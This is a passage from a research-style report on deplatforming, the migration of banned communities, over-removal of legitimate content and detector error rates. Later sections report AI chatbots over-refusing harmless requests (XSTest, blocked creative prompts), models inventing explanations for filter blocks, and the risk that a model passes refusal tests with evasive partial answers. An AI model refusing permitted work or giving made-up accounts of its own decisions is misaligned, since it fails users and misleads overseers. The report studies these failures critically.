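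Posts per person rose because the less active members had stayed behind, as in the invented example. To check whether the ban had angered a core of members into posting more, the researchers searched for people who had kept the same username, and found 8,651 on The_Donald's new site and 286 on the incel site. These people had been far more active than average on Reddit. After the move, the typical one posted about 40 per cent less on The_Donald's site and 30 per cent less on the incel site. The most active people cut back most, though some of that would have happened anyway, since people who have had an unusually busy few months tend to return to normal.

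The evidence on hostility is mixed. The researchers used Google's Perspective software to score posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or women. On The_Donald's new site, the share of these posts that counted as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or about two fifths, and then gradually fell. Posts by people with matching usernames also became more toxic, so the rise was not only due to who had moved. The incels showed no significant change in toxicity. However, a cruder count of angry, sexual and swear words rose by 8 to 10 per cent among the matched members of both communities.

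The new sites also had no Reddit staff to enforce rules, so some of the extra hostility may be what members of The_Donald had always wanted to write rather than a change in their views.

### Leaders who had prepared

Leaders helped both communities move. The moderators of r/The_Donald set up a backup site in 2019, advertised it at the top of the forum for months, and let members reserve their Reddit usernames there. A leading member of r/Incels had discussed a move with the moderators before the ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose these two cases partly because the migrations were organised and public, so the results may not apply to a group that scatters across private channels.

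Kiwi Farms was better prepared than either, because its operator controlled the software and could restore the whole forum from a copy. Its members harass people online, and some of their targets have killed themselves. In August 2022, after a member made a false report that sent armed police to a Canadian trans activist's home, the activist began campaigning for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protects websites from overload attacks, dropped it on 3 September, and several other companies followed.

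Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) tracked the result in *No Easy Way Out*, using 10.1 million posts from the forum, messages from its Telegram channels and estimates of web traffic. The forum went offline completely for about a week in September and again in October. Members moved to Telegram while it was down and returned as soon as it came back. Posts on a rival forum did not rise significantly. By the end of 2022, daily posts, active users and traffic had all fallen by about half. The members who stayed posted nearly as often as before, so most of the fall came from people leaving.

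The researchers report that 87 per cent of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because they seem to cover everyone who had posted since the forum opened in 2013. Many of those roughly 57,600 people must have lost interest long before the campaign. Daily activity, which fell by half, is a better measure.

The campaign also publicised the forum. Web searches for it rose sevenfold for a few days, and nearly 1,500 apparent newcomers posted after the disruption. Their posts were at first more than twice as toxic as before, but within weeks they fell to the same level as everyone else's. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off a forum's services will probably not close it unless somebody also stops the people who maintain it.

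### A destination that was already there

Voat, a near copy of Reddit with very little moderation, operated from 2014 to 2020 and took in members of several banned forums. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compares arrivals from r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon forum that Reddit banned in September 2018, with those from r/fatpeoplehate, banned in 2015. It estimates that 20 per cent of the QAnon forum's 24,569 participants left Reddit for Voat, against 4 per cent of the 70,739 in r/fatpeoplehate. Others joined Voat but kept using Reddit.

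Both groups posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, and their posts were more often toxic. The toxic share rose from 28 to 36 per cent for the QAnon group and from 25 to 35 per cent for r/fatpeoplehate. The QAnon group also restored some of its old connections. About 17 per cent of the pairs of people who had commented on the same posts on Reddit did so again on Voat, more than chance would produce. The figure for r/fatpeoplehate was 9 per cent, which chance could explain.

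Monti and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory becomes part of its believers' identity in a way that mocking strangers does not. This is plausible, but they studied only one forum of each kind, and the bans came three years apart. In 2015 Voat was so small that the new arrivals crashed its servers. By 2018 it already had several QAnon communities that newcomers could join. Monti and colleagues also count any unusual rise in new members in the six months after a ban as migration from Reddit, so their estimates may include people who heard about QAnon elsewhere.

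Newcomers can also change the platform they move to. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, studied six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Their average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, while scores in the equivalent Reddit communities changed little. Few newcomers became well connected, so the rise seems to have come from how many arrived rather than from new leaders among them. After the QAnon ban, newcomers mostly joined conspiracy theory communities, and toxicity in the general ones levelled off.

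The researchers could not follow individuals from one site to the other. They counted anyone who first posted between one major ban and the next as a newcomer, whether or not that person came from a banned forum. The rise was also gradual, with no consistent jump when the bans happened. Voat's lax rules might have caused much of it by attracting people who wanted to be abusive.

Tracking people between platforms is difficult, and the share of posts that discuss moving is a poor substitute because it can fall while many users are arriving. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in the 90 days after the r/fatpeoplehate ban, posts and comments in its Voat counterpart rose from 180 to 46,750, while the share that discussed moving from Reddit fell from 3.8 to 0.6 per cent. A program that searched for such discussion was also wrong about four times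 out of five, so Ahmed relied on a person's reading of 609 posts.

Whether people can still use the old service also affects how much they use a new one. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) examined Gettr, an imitation of Twitter that attracted the American far right. It compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53 per cent of the banned group were active on Gettr, against 10 per cent of the others, who mostly kept using Twitter. In January 2022 the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr, brought many followers, and left ten days later after criticising it. Many other users also left, but those banned from Twitter stayed.

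Users banned from Twitter and users with accounts on both sites were about equally toxic on Gettr. Those with both accounts were more toxic on Twitter, where they could insult their opponents. So an isolated site does not always make people ruder. But Mekacher and colleagues had no access to the banned users' old tweets and therefore could not tell whether those users had changed. They also studied only verified Gettr users, many of whom had an audience to rebuild, which gave them more reason to persist than ordinary followers have.

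People who use both a banned community's new site and the original platform can bring some of the hostility back. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that members of The_Donald who used both the new site and Reddit became more toxic on Reddit too. In the 2022 study, a person's behaviour, including the emotions in their posts, helped predict whether they would join the new site. Ties to other members helped predict whether they would also keep using Reddit.

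None of these studies followed a religious high-control group. Such a group might move more easily than a Reddit forum, because it has a leader who can tell everyone where to go, and its members often already meet in private chats. But if a platform acted early, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recommend, the group would have fewer members to take with it.

### Islamic State on Telegram

Supporters of Islamic State who lost their Twitter accounts often moved to Telegram. Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated action against jihadist networks there in October 2018 and November 2019. Amarasingam, Maher and Winter compared the two operations in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. They used 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups.

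The 2018 operation had only a modest effect. After the 2019 operation, the numbers of jihadist posts and of people posting them fell sharply and were still low when the researchers wrote their report. Supporters created 105 new channels after the second operation, compared with 12 after the first, but the new channels lasted an average of only 14 days in 2019, compared with 302 days in 2018. The 2019 channels published 57 posts a day, up from five, perhaps because their owners expected to lose them.

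The count of new channels would therefore have been misleading by itself, because it rose almost ninefold while the network was collapsing. The researchers attribute the difference to sustained pressure and to the offline police work that accompanied the 2019 removals. Because the removals and the police work happened together, the comparison can't show how much the removals achieved alone.

Supporters then tried other services, including Twitter again and smaller messaging apps such as TamTam and Hoop Messenger. The links they shared on Telegram show where they were trying to go, but not how many arrived. Some probably didn't move to another service at all. VOX-Pol's *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For*, by a researcher who kept in touch with supporters, mentions one who dropped out after Twitter's removals because he had married and was expecting a child,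 and another who "got busy with school". Two cases prove little about other supporters, but it is hard to tell from post counts whether someone has lost interest or moved to a private chat.

### A regulator and a suicide forum

The best-documented recent self-harm case is a forum that the British regulator Ofcom has deliberately not named. Press and campaigners have linked it to more than 130 deaths in the UK. It was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act, and in May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000 for failing to protect people in the UK from illegal content that encourages or assists suicide.

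The US-based provider had not paid by July, but it had blocked the vast majority of UK users. *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that the regulator then stopped because it can ask a court to make internet companies block a site only while the site is breaking the rules. Ofcom also has no power over what the forum shows to people in other countries. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned the decision.

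BBC's *Suicide forum fined £950,000 for not blocking UK users* reports that a copy of the forum appeared under a new name in November 2025. The Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline, alerted Ofcom, and UK users lost access again. But Ofcom gives no figures for where the forum's users went. They might have called a helpline, found a similar forum, asked a chatbot or talked to no one. These outcomes differ so much that a fall in visits to the forum, though welcome, would not be enough to judge the policy.

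Ofcom also reports that major search engines have removed links to the forum. If Reddit's quarantines are any guide, this may do more good than blocking existing members. Even if every regular member moved to another forum, removing the links could still save the life of someone who would otherwise have found this one during a crisis.

### What a refused user loses

A banned community has to move together, but someone ChatGPT refuses can ask another assistant the same question within a minute. They can also open a companion app, download a model and run it themselves, or ask on a forum.

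The four measures need some adjustment for chatbots. It still makes sense to measure how many refused users go elsewhere and how much they use the new service. How extreme they become will depend partly on the new service's replies, since its model writes half of the conversation. A chatbot has no community for newcomers to join, but a lax service can advertise to people stricter services have turned away.

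How much a person loses by moving also depends on what they want. Someone who wants a single fact loses nothing by switching, but someone who has talked to the same companion character every night for a year may lose a good deal, even if another app offers a character with the same name. The first kind of user resembles the casual members of r/fatpeoplehate, and the second resembles the believers who rebuilt their QAnon circle on Voat. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that a single switching rate for all refused users would not be very informative.

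### After Character.AI barred minors

The closest thing to a test came in late 2025, when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s. The service lets people talk to more than 10 million user-created characters. The company faced several lawsuits over harm to young people, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old who had taken his own life. It announced the change in October, calling it a precedent for teenage safety, according to Fortune (2025), and the rule took effect on 25 November. *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* (Jones) reports that the website had about 184 million visits a month at the time, so even a small share of its users would have been a large group.

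Some of them looked for alternatives. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes Reddit threads where many teenagers asked where to go and small developers competed to answer. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Minh Luong said he gained the first 10,000 users of his platform, OpenCharacter, mainly by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. The platform later reached 100,000 users.

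These places may well be worse than the one the teenagers left. The Bureau's reporters reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites, many of which asked users only to tick a box to prove their age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Another site, Seewa AI, told users that their chats were encrypted, but its developer could read every conversation. But Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users, and a reporter looking for disturbing characters will find them even if few people use them.

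None of these figures shows how many minors switched. The developers supplied their own numbers, OpenCharacter collected no data on age, and some of its users may have come from Character.AI before the ban. The article also cites an estimate of 46 to 91 million monthly visits from the UK to companion sites, but gives no figure from before the ban for comparison. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about Character.AI, has a category for posts about joining the service or moving to other platforms. Such posts can show why people want to leave and which services they mention, but as Ahmed's work on Voat shows, they can't be used to count how many people moved.

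Some minors may not have left. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that Character.AI enforced its age limits weakly and that it was easy to sign up with a false age. Others may have stopped using companion chatbots, which could be a relief or a loss. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on these chatbots, some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to a sudden and total ban. They had used the characters to cope with difficult feelings, and they wanted time to adjust and a replacement. Leaving the old service in place was not harmless either, since the same study includes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual roleplay after being told that the user was underage.

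There seems to be no published figure for how many of Character.AI's under-18 users moved to other apps, stayed by giving a false age, or gave up chatbots. A company that measures app use with people's consent could compare 17-year-olds, who lost open-ended chat, with 18-year-olds, who kept it, before and after November 2025. If the younger group's use of other companion apps rose more, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much use moved to those apps, although false ages would make the estimate too low.

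### When a company withdraws a model

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users had become attached to, is a second possible test. It differs from a refusal because everyone lost the model, whatever they used it for, but it also left users free to go elsewhere. Many protested publicly under the tag #Keep4o.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of these posts by theme. One theme covered alternatives, such as switching to another company's model or finding another way to reach the old one. The largest group of posts, about 30 per cent, dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. The study counts posts, so it doesn't show how many people cancelled a subscription, and it leaves out anyone who left without posting.

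*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that switching chatbots is always easy. Users described the time they had spent learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and some wrote as if OpenAI had taken away a trusted colleague. A rival model could answer their questions but would not restore what they had lost. There seems to be no published measurement of switching in this case either. OpenAI knows how many people closed their accounts, but it would need data from other companies to know where they went.

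### Downloadable models

Operators can do least about users who move to open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. No company can then close the user's account, read the conversation or withdraw the model. People can also remove a model's safety training. Luong let OpenCharacter's users connect models that others had altered this way, and he said these models would "pretty much say anything".

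A downloaded model may be less capable than the best assistants, but that hardly matters for most of the misuse discussed here. Models from a year or two ago could write a recruiter's warm message to a lonely student, or a script for turning her against her mother. The user still needs the hardware, the patience and the wish to run a model.

Cristina López G, who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users form communities to teach one another how to build chatbots with no safeguards. A refused user can therefore still end up in a group. These communities would be easier to study than private conversations, since some of them presumably meet in public. A researcher could count their members and newcomers before and after a company tightens the rules on a major assistant, as others did with Reddit and Voat.

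## Who is silenced by mistake

Platforms sometimes remove the posts or accounts of people they never meant to target. A woman whose holiday photograph shows old scars, or a man who quotes his former guru to warn others, may use much the same pictures and words as the people a platform is trying to stop. Over-removal means taking down content that a rule was not meant to cover. Rules about a whole subject, such as self-harm or terrorism, are especially prone to it, because the people most hurt by that subject have the most reason to talk about it.

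Sometimes moderators or their software misapply a sound rule. In 2017 Facebook removed a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" as a terrorist or criminal organisation, although it stated in its own training manuals that the breakaway Chechen republic did not violate the rules. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues describe the case in a 2019 publication by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and two partners. In other cases, moderators follow a rule as written, but the rule is too broad. More accurate software might have kept the Chechen group online, but it would enforce an overbroad rule more thoroughly.

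### Scars and recovery

On 7 February 2019 Instagram banned all graphic images of self-harm, such as pictures of cutting. It had previously allowed them when users were admitting to self-harm, because experts had said this could help people get support. In *Changes We're Making to Do More*, Mosseri (2019), the head of Instagram, explained that the company's advisers still wanted young people to have safe places to talk about self-harm, but thought a graphic picture could promote it even when the person posting was admitting to a struggle.

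Instagram left up pictures of healed scars but hid them from search, hashtags and recommendations, because removing them might stigmatise or isolate people in distress. Later that year it extended its self-harm ban to drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics with graphic imagery, according to iMore's *Instagram extends its ban on self-harm depiction to fictional posts*.

Platforms have good reason to restrict such images. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 5,294 people about the rules that Instagram and other platforms had introduced in 2019. About nine in ten respondents were under 25, and nearly all had a history of self-harm. Of those with that history, 77 per cent said that seeing self-harm content online had led them to harm themselves more severely. Most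 respondents had come across such content without searching for it.

In the same survey, 609 people, about 12 per cent of respondents, said they had had a post censored or removed. Of the 1,027 who answered a question about platforms removing content because of visible scars, about 90 per cent called the experience harmful or extremely harmful. More people answered that question than reported a censored or removed post, so it isn't clear that all of them had lost one. In focus groups held before the survey, people mentioned prom pictures that a platform had marked with a warning because scars were showing. Survey respondents split almost evenly on whether the restrictions made social media safer, but 79 per cent thought the restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated.

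The sample was not representative, and people find it hard to judge what caused something in their own lives. Both findings have these weaknesses, so it would be odd to accept one and dismiss the other. They are also compatible, since the ban protects people who view the pictures and hurts some of those who post them, and many people do both.

Some young people distinguish between fresh wounds and old scars much as Instagram does. In workshops for *#BeSeen*, a British study of self-harm imagery, one teenager wanted to restrict pictures of fresh cuts but not pictures that happened to include scars, since the person in them was trying to move on. Others wanted to block all such images. Much of the harm may therefore come from enforcement that removes pictures the written rule allows. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a review of earlier research,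 adds that indiscriminate removal will also remove pictures of injuries unrelated to self-harm.

Removing posts can also deprive people of support from others with the same illness, though the value of that support varies a great deal. *That You Just Know You're Not Alone* reports interviews with people who ran Instagram accounts about recovering from an eating disorder. Some protected themselves by unfollowing accounts that made them feel worse, taking breaks and finding support offline. They thought Instagram helped only people who already wanted to change. *Young Australian Women's Views on Peer Support for Self-Harm* similarly suggests that seeing other people's self-harm may deter someone with a strong wish to recover, while a badly moderated group can make self-harm seem normal or even competitive.

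These are small interview studies, so they can't show how many people benefit. But if they are right, the same post can help one reader and harm another, and a moderator who sees only the post can't tell which readers it will help. *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) draws on two years of observing and interviewing people with eating disorders, and argues that platforms do not treat all expressions of mental illness equally. TikTok users had the same problem when the platform blocked a recovery hashtag and they had to misspell it.

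### Former members and outlawed believers

Platforms may mistakenly remove warnings from former members of high-control groups because the warnings repeat the group's name and slogans. Newcombe and colleagues think online communities of former members help people leave, so a platform that deletes their discussions restores some of the isolation that the group imposed. The evidence consists of cases that Inform's staff know about. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these discussions platforms have removed.

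A group can also use a platform's rules against its critics. In 1995 organisations that hold the Church of Scientology's copyrights sued Dennis Erlich, a former minister, for posting parts of the founder's writings in an online discussion group where he criticised the church. They also sued the services that carried his posts. A former member who wants to prove what a group teaches has to quote it, and a service that wants to avoid trouble may delete the quotation. A leader can also tell hundreds of followers to report a critic's video.

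States can do more damage than any group. In April 2017 Russia's Supreme Court declared the national organisation of the Jehovah's Witnesses extremist and ordered it to close. Courts have since jailed members for holding religious meetings, although the Witnesses are pacifists who refuse military service. In 1999 China banned Falun Gong, which combines meditation exercises with moral teaching. The Chinese government's term for the movement is usually translated as "evil cult". In September 2019 the Guardian published leaked TikTok guidelines that required moderators to censor videos mentioning Falun Gong. TikTok said it had already withdrawn them.

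Newcombe and colleagues call it "extremely problematic" to legislate for good and bad religions, and these two cases show why a platform should not copy such a law into its rules. But a group that a state persecutes may still mistreat its own members. Former Jehovah's Witnesses in many countries describe losing their families because the religion tells members to shun people who leave. Blocking the religion's name would stop a believer in Moscow from praying with others online and a former member in Manchester from saying what shunning did to her.

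American platforms have mostly relied on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues, and neither religion is on it. But using a list doesn't guarantee that moderators will act only against the groups on it. Of the groups that want an independent Kurdistan, governments consider only the Kurdistan Workers' Party a terrorist organisation, yet other Kurdish activists say Facebook has repeatedly removed posts that broke no rule.

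### "Shaheed" and the war in Syria

English speakers usually translate the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr". Extremists use it to glorify people who died while committing terrorist acts. Others use it for soldiers and for victims of political violence or natural disasters, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Until 2024 Meta treated the word as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post. Meta made no exception for news reports, neutral discussion or even condemnation. It thought it likely that this word led to more removals than any other word or phrase.

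According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the rule didn't cover the word on its own or when it referred to people who were not on the list. It should therefore not have affected a bereaved parent who used the word for a child killed in an air strike. But Meta accepted that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that praised nobody, particularly by Arabic speakers. It began to review the rule in 2020, could not agree on a replacement, and in February 2023 asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation.

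In March 2024 the board advised Meta to end the blanket ban. It recommended removing a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta has listed. Even then, the post could stay up if it reported on the person, discussed them neutrally or condemned them. The board had delayed its opinion after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 to check whether the advice would still be sound during a war, and decided that it was.

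CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) warned that the change could let terrorist propaganda through, and urged Meta to spend more on enforcing its other rules. This concern was reasonable because someone who wants to praise a bomber can leave out the weapon. Meta then tried the board's test on a sample of real posts and concluded that the three signs caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much else. In July 2024 it agreed to adopt the recommendation in full. Meta gave no figures from this trial. It also declined to publish its software's accuracy by language or region, so Arabic speakers can't check whether Meta makes more mistakes with their posts than with English ones.

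Platforms enforcing rules against terrorism also remove videos by people who record it. By May 2019, at least 206,077 videos documenting human rights violations, many of them from Syria, had become unavailable on YouTube, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues. They included 381 videos of air strikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. YouTube had trained software to recognise extremist videos, and footage of a bombing can look much the same whether the uploader was celebrating it or collecting evidence. Some owners may have taken down their own videos, so the 206,077 may not all be YouTube's mistakes.

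Restored videos are better evidence of mistakes, because YouTube had to agree to put them back. TRT World reports that the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage, has helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017. YouTube also applied a rule meant to weaken Islamic State when it deleted the account of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, whose activists opposed Islamic State and documented its abuses. YouTube later restored the account.

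These deletions can affect trials. In a Swedish case against a former Syrian rebel, posts on Facebook and Twitter helped establish that only 41 hours had passed between the capture of seven soldiers and their execution. The International Criminal Court relied largely on videos from social media for seven of the incidents in its warrants for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli.

Human Rights Watch's *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020) found that 619 of the 5,396 posts and videos cited in the organisation's own reports, or 11 per cent, were no longer available. This probably understates the loss, because nobody could cite a video that software had deleted before anyone watched it. The companies refused to give Human Rights Watch access to the missing material. It accepts that platforms should quickly remove content that incites violence, but wants an independent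 archive to keep copies for investigators.

An archive would also be useful in cases involving high-control groups. When YouTube closed the main channel of TB Joshua's church, it stopped the broadcasts, but it may also have removed recordings that survivors could use to support their accounts. Sharing digital fingerprints between platforms, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue recommends for 764, makes mistakes more damaging, because one wrong entry in a shared database can lead several services to remove the same video.

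### Why most flags can be wrong

Broad rules and careless enforcement cause only some of these mistakes. Even an accurate detector will mostly flag the wrong people if the behaviour it looks for is rare enough.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people per million users. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Both rates are invented, but they would be good for a real detector.

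The detector correctly flags 1,425 people and misses 75. It also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, or 1 per cent. About one in eight of its 11,410 flags is therefore correct. The detector classifies 99 per cent of users correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because healthy users far outnumber the people it is meant to find.

OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, using a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the detector above screened for that disease, about one flag in 106 would be correct. Recruiters for violent movements may well be that rare among an assistant's users. False flags can also inflate estimates of how common a problem is. Anyone who counted the flags in the earlier example would conclude that 1.1 per cent of users were at risk, more than seven times the true share.

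The operator can demand stronger evidence before it flags anyone. Suppose that a stricter setting catches only 60 per cent of the people at risk but wrongly flags just 0.05 per cent of the rest:

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk flagged | 1,425 | 900 |
| People at risk missed | 75 | 600 |
| Other people flagged | 9,985 | 499 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 64% |

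The better setting depends on what happens after a flag. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *B* the good done by acting on a correct flag and *C* the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a flag brings up a helpful message, *C* is small. If reaching one person at risk does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary message does harm, *p* has to be only about 2 per cent. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds 525 correct flags and 9,486 wrong ones, so about one extra flag in 19, or 5 per cent, is right. The loose setting is worth having because this is above the 2 per cent needed.

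The answer changes if a flag leads to a ban. Suppose the detector looks for violent recruiters, and banning an innocent person does twice as much harm as banning a recruiter does good. Then *p* has to be above 67 per cent, and even the strict setting in the table would fall slightly short. Banning someone who is thinking about suicide could do harm even when the flag is right, so no degree of accuracy would justify it.

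Wrong flags will probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as nurses, crime novelists, the bereaved, people in recovery, and former members trying to work out what happened to them. The calculation assumes that the errors are spread evenly, in which case a 1 per cent weekly error rate would give a typical user an unnecessary message about once every two years, which hardly matters. But someone who gets a helpline number every time she mentions her old group may stop mentioning it. The value of *C* therefore rises with repetition, and an operator could reduce it by noticing when a user has already seen the message and said she is safe.

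Public pressure mostly, and understandably, pushes operators to intervene more readily. A missed case can end in a death and a lawsuit, while ten thousand unnecessary interventions will probably produce only some complaints on Reddit. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and failed to block a harmful reply, and said that it was adjusting the thresholds.

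### From refusing to answering safely

The chatbot equivalent of over-removal is over-refusal, which means declining a request that was safe to answer. Early chatbots did this often. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright, apparently because it reacted to single words, much as a filter would.

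Refusals of that kind have become much rarer. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) says that vague rules had often led chatbots to restrict speech too much, but that some models had become more open by April 2025. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its Claude 4 models refused well under 1 per cent of harmless requests. This is encouraging, but Anthropic used its own questions, and most of them presumably look harmless. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models treat a message that quotes a suicide note or a recruiter's script for a legitimate reason.

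OpenAI has also tested whether extra caution makes ChatGPT worse for ordinary use. It gave the model safety summaries, which are meant to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, replies with and without the summaries were broadly comparable, and users had no meaningful preference between them. The summaries are therefore unlikely to make ChatGPT much worse for users in general, but they could still do serious harm to a small group, such as former members or bereaved parents, whose chats would barely affect the average.

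Part of the improvement comes from a change in how developers train models. Under the older approach, a model learned to answer acceptable requests fully and refuse unacceptable ones. This works badly when the same question could come from a recruiter or from a recruit's sister, since the model has to guess who is asking. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began using a method it calls safe completion, which judges the reply instead of the request during training. It penalizes an unsafe reply according to how dangerous it is and rewards a safe one for being useful, even if it leaves something out.

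A user who asks how a particular group persuades people to cut off their parents could be a member's sister or a recruiter. A model that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable might refuse, because the answer could serve as a manual. A model that aims for a safe reply doesn't have to decide which of them is asking. It can describe the usual steps, the signs a relative would notice and some ways of staying in touch, without writing a script for the group to use. The sister gets most of what she needs, and the recruiter learns little he didn't already know.

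A drawback of this method is that everybody gets the limited answer, much as ChatGPT's new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply to historians too. A partial answer is also harder to notice than a refusal, and a test that counts refusals would miss it. A model could pass such a test by answering every question about a group with two polite sentences and a suggestion to consult a professional.

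### How users experience moderation

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of how people experience these systems. It first reviews the late-2024 policies of 14 American tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Only five clearly explained how to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked requests or deleted pictures. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users unhappy with a blurred result to try a different prompt.

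The researchers then collected Reddit posts about moderation in creative tasks, such as writing stories or making pictures, and studied a random sample of 130 posts with 3,839 comments, covering six tools. Users of all six said the systems ignored the context of creative work, for instance by blocking violence in a horror story. Users of five reported that harmless prompts set off the filters. One person could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, and another had one of four pencil sketches of foxes blocked. A third described thinking of something to try, then giving up for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings".

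Explanations often didn't help. Some notices gave no reason beyond a breach of policy. When users asked the chatbot why it had blocked something, it sometimes made up an answer, because a separate filter had made the decision and the model had no record of why. Appeals could also be slow. One user whom OpenAI had banned over image requests waited five months to get the account back.

People rarely post on Reddit about a filter that worked properly, so the sample cannot show how often any of this happens. Gao and colleagues still found users who were glad of the restrictions, and plenty of examples of the tools blocking pornography, scams and hate speech. The study also leaves out questions about health or religion, and many of its examples come from image generators that blocked particular words. Current assistants understand far more context than the tools of 2024. That progress is less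 likely to have fixed the lack of appeals, because companies decide whether to offer them.

Some users complained about answers that the tools had not refused. They said the writing was often bland or relentlessly positive, and that the models avoided debatable subjects even when no rule applied. Gao and colleagues attribute this mostly to training that favours widely accepted opinions. These answers are an early example of partial responses that a count of refusals would miss.

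### A private mistake

An assistant can ask users what they mean, which gives it one large advantage over a platform in avoiding silencing the wrong person. A moderator who finds the word "shaheed" in a post has to guess what the writer meant. When a message is ambiguous, an assistant can ask whether the user is worried about someone, writing a story or thinking of hurting herself, and then adjust its reply. If it misunderstands her, she can explain and try again within seconds, which is faster than any appeal to YouTube.

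Relying on users to explain their situation works best for people who are confident and articulate. A 17-year-old who has just left a closed religious community may read a refusal as confirmation that she should not have asked. She may also hesitate to explain her situation to a company because her old group taught her not to confide in outsiders. And an assistant that asks still has to decide how much it could safely say if the answer were a lie.

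The other disadvantage is that nobody else sees the refusal. When YouTube deleted the Syrian videos, archivists noticed the broken links and could count the missing videos and argue for their return. A former member whose post disappears can tell others in the same discussion. If an assistant gives a thousand former members a vague answer about the same group, each sees one disappointing reply and has no way of knowing about the rest.

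Gao and colleagues note that social media policies also leave people with few options after a moderation decision. Syrian activists may be unable to appeal when YouTube deletes their footage because they are dead, in prison or without access to their email. But a platform's user can at least point to a particular post. An assistant could give users a specific reply to contest by marking each one that a filter has blocked or shortened, giving the real reason, and letting the user send that exchange to a person for review.

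The University of Chicago, where Gao's team works, lists further recommendations from the study, including replacing some blocks with warnings and publishing lists of banned terms. Warnings make sense for the same reason that a threshold can be loose when it triggers only a helpful message. Publishing the terms is a worse idea where users are trying to evade the filter, because they would know exactly which words to misspell. Telling a user why a request failed reveals much less.

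Gahntz asked in 2023 whether AI companies should report how often they reject prompts and why. That would be a useful start, but a company could lower its rejection rate by replacing refusals with vague answers. Outside reviewers could provide more information by checking a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and publishing how often the assistant intervened wrongly or withheld a safe answer, broken down by subject and language. The Oversight Board asked Meta for a similar breakdown of its software's accuracy, and Meta said that it did not intend to collect and share the data.

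## Warnings, redirected searches and counter-messages

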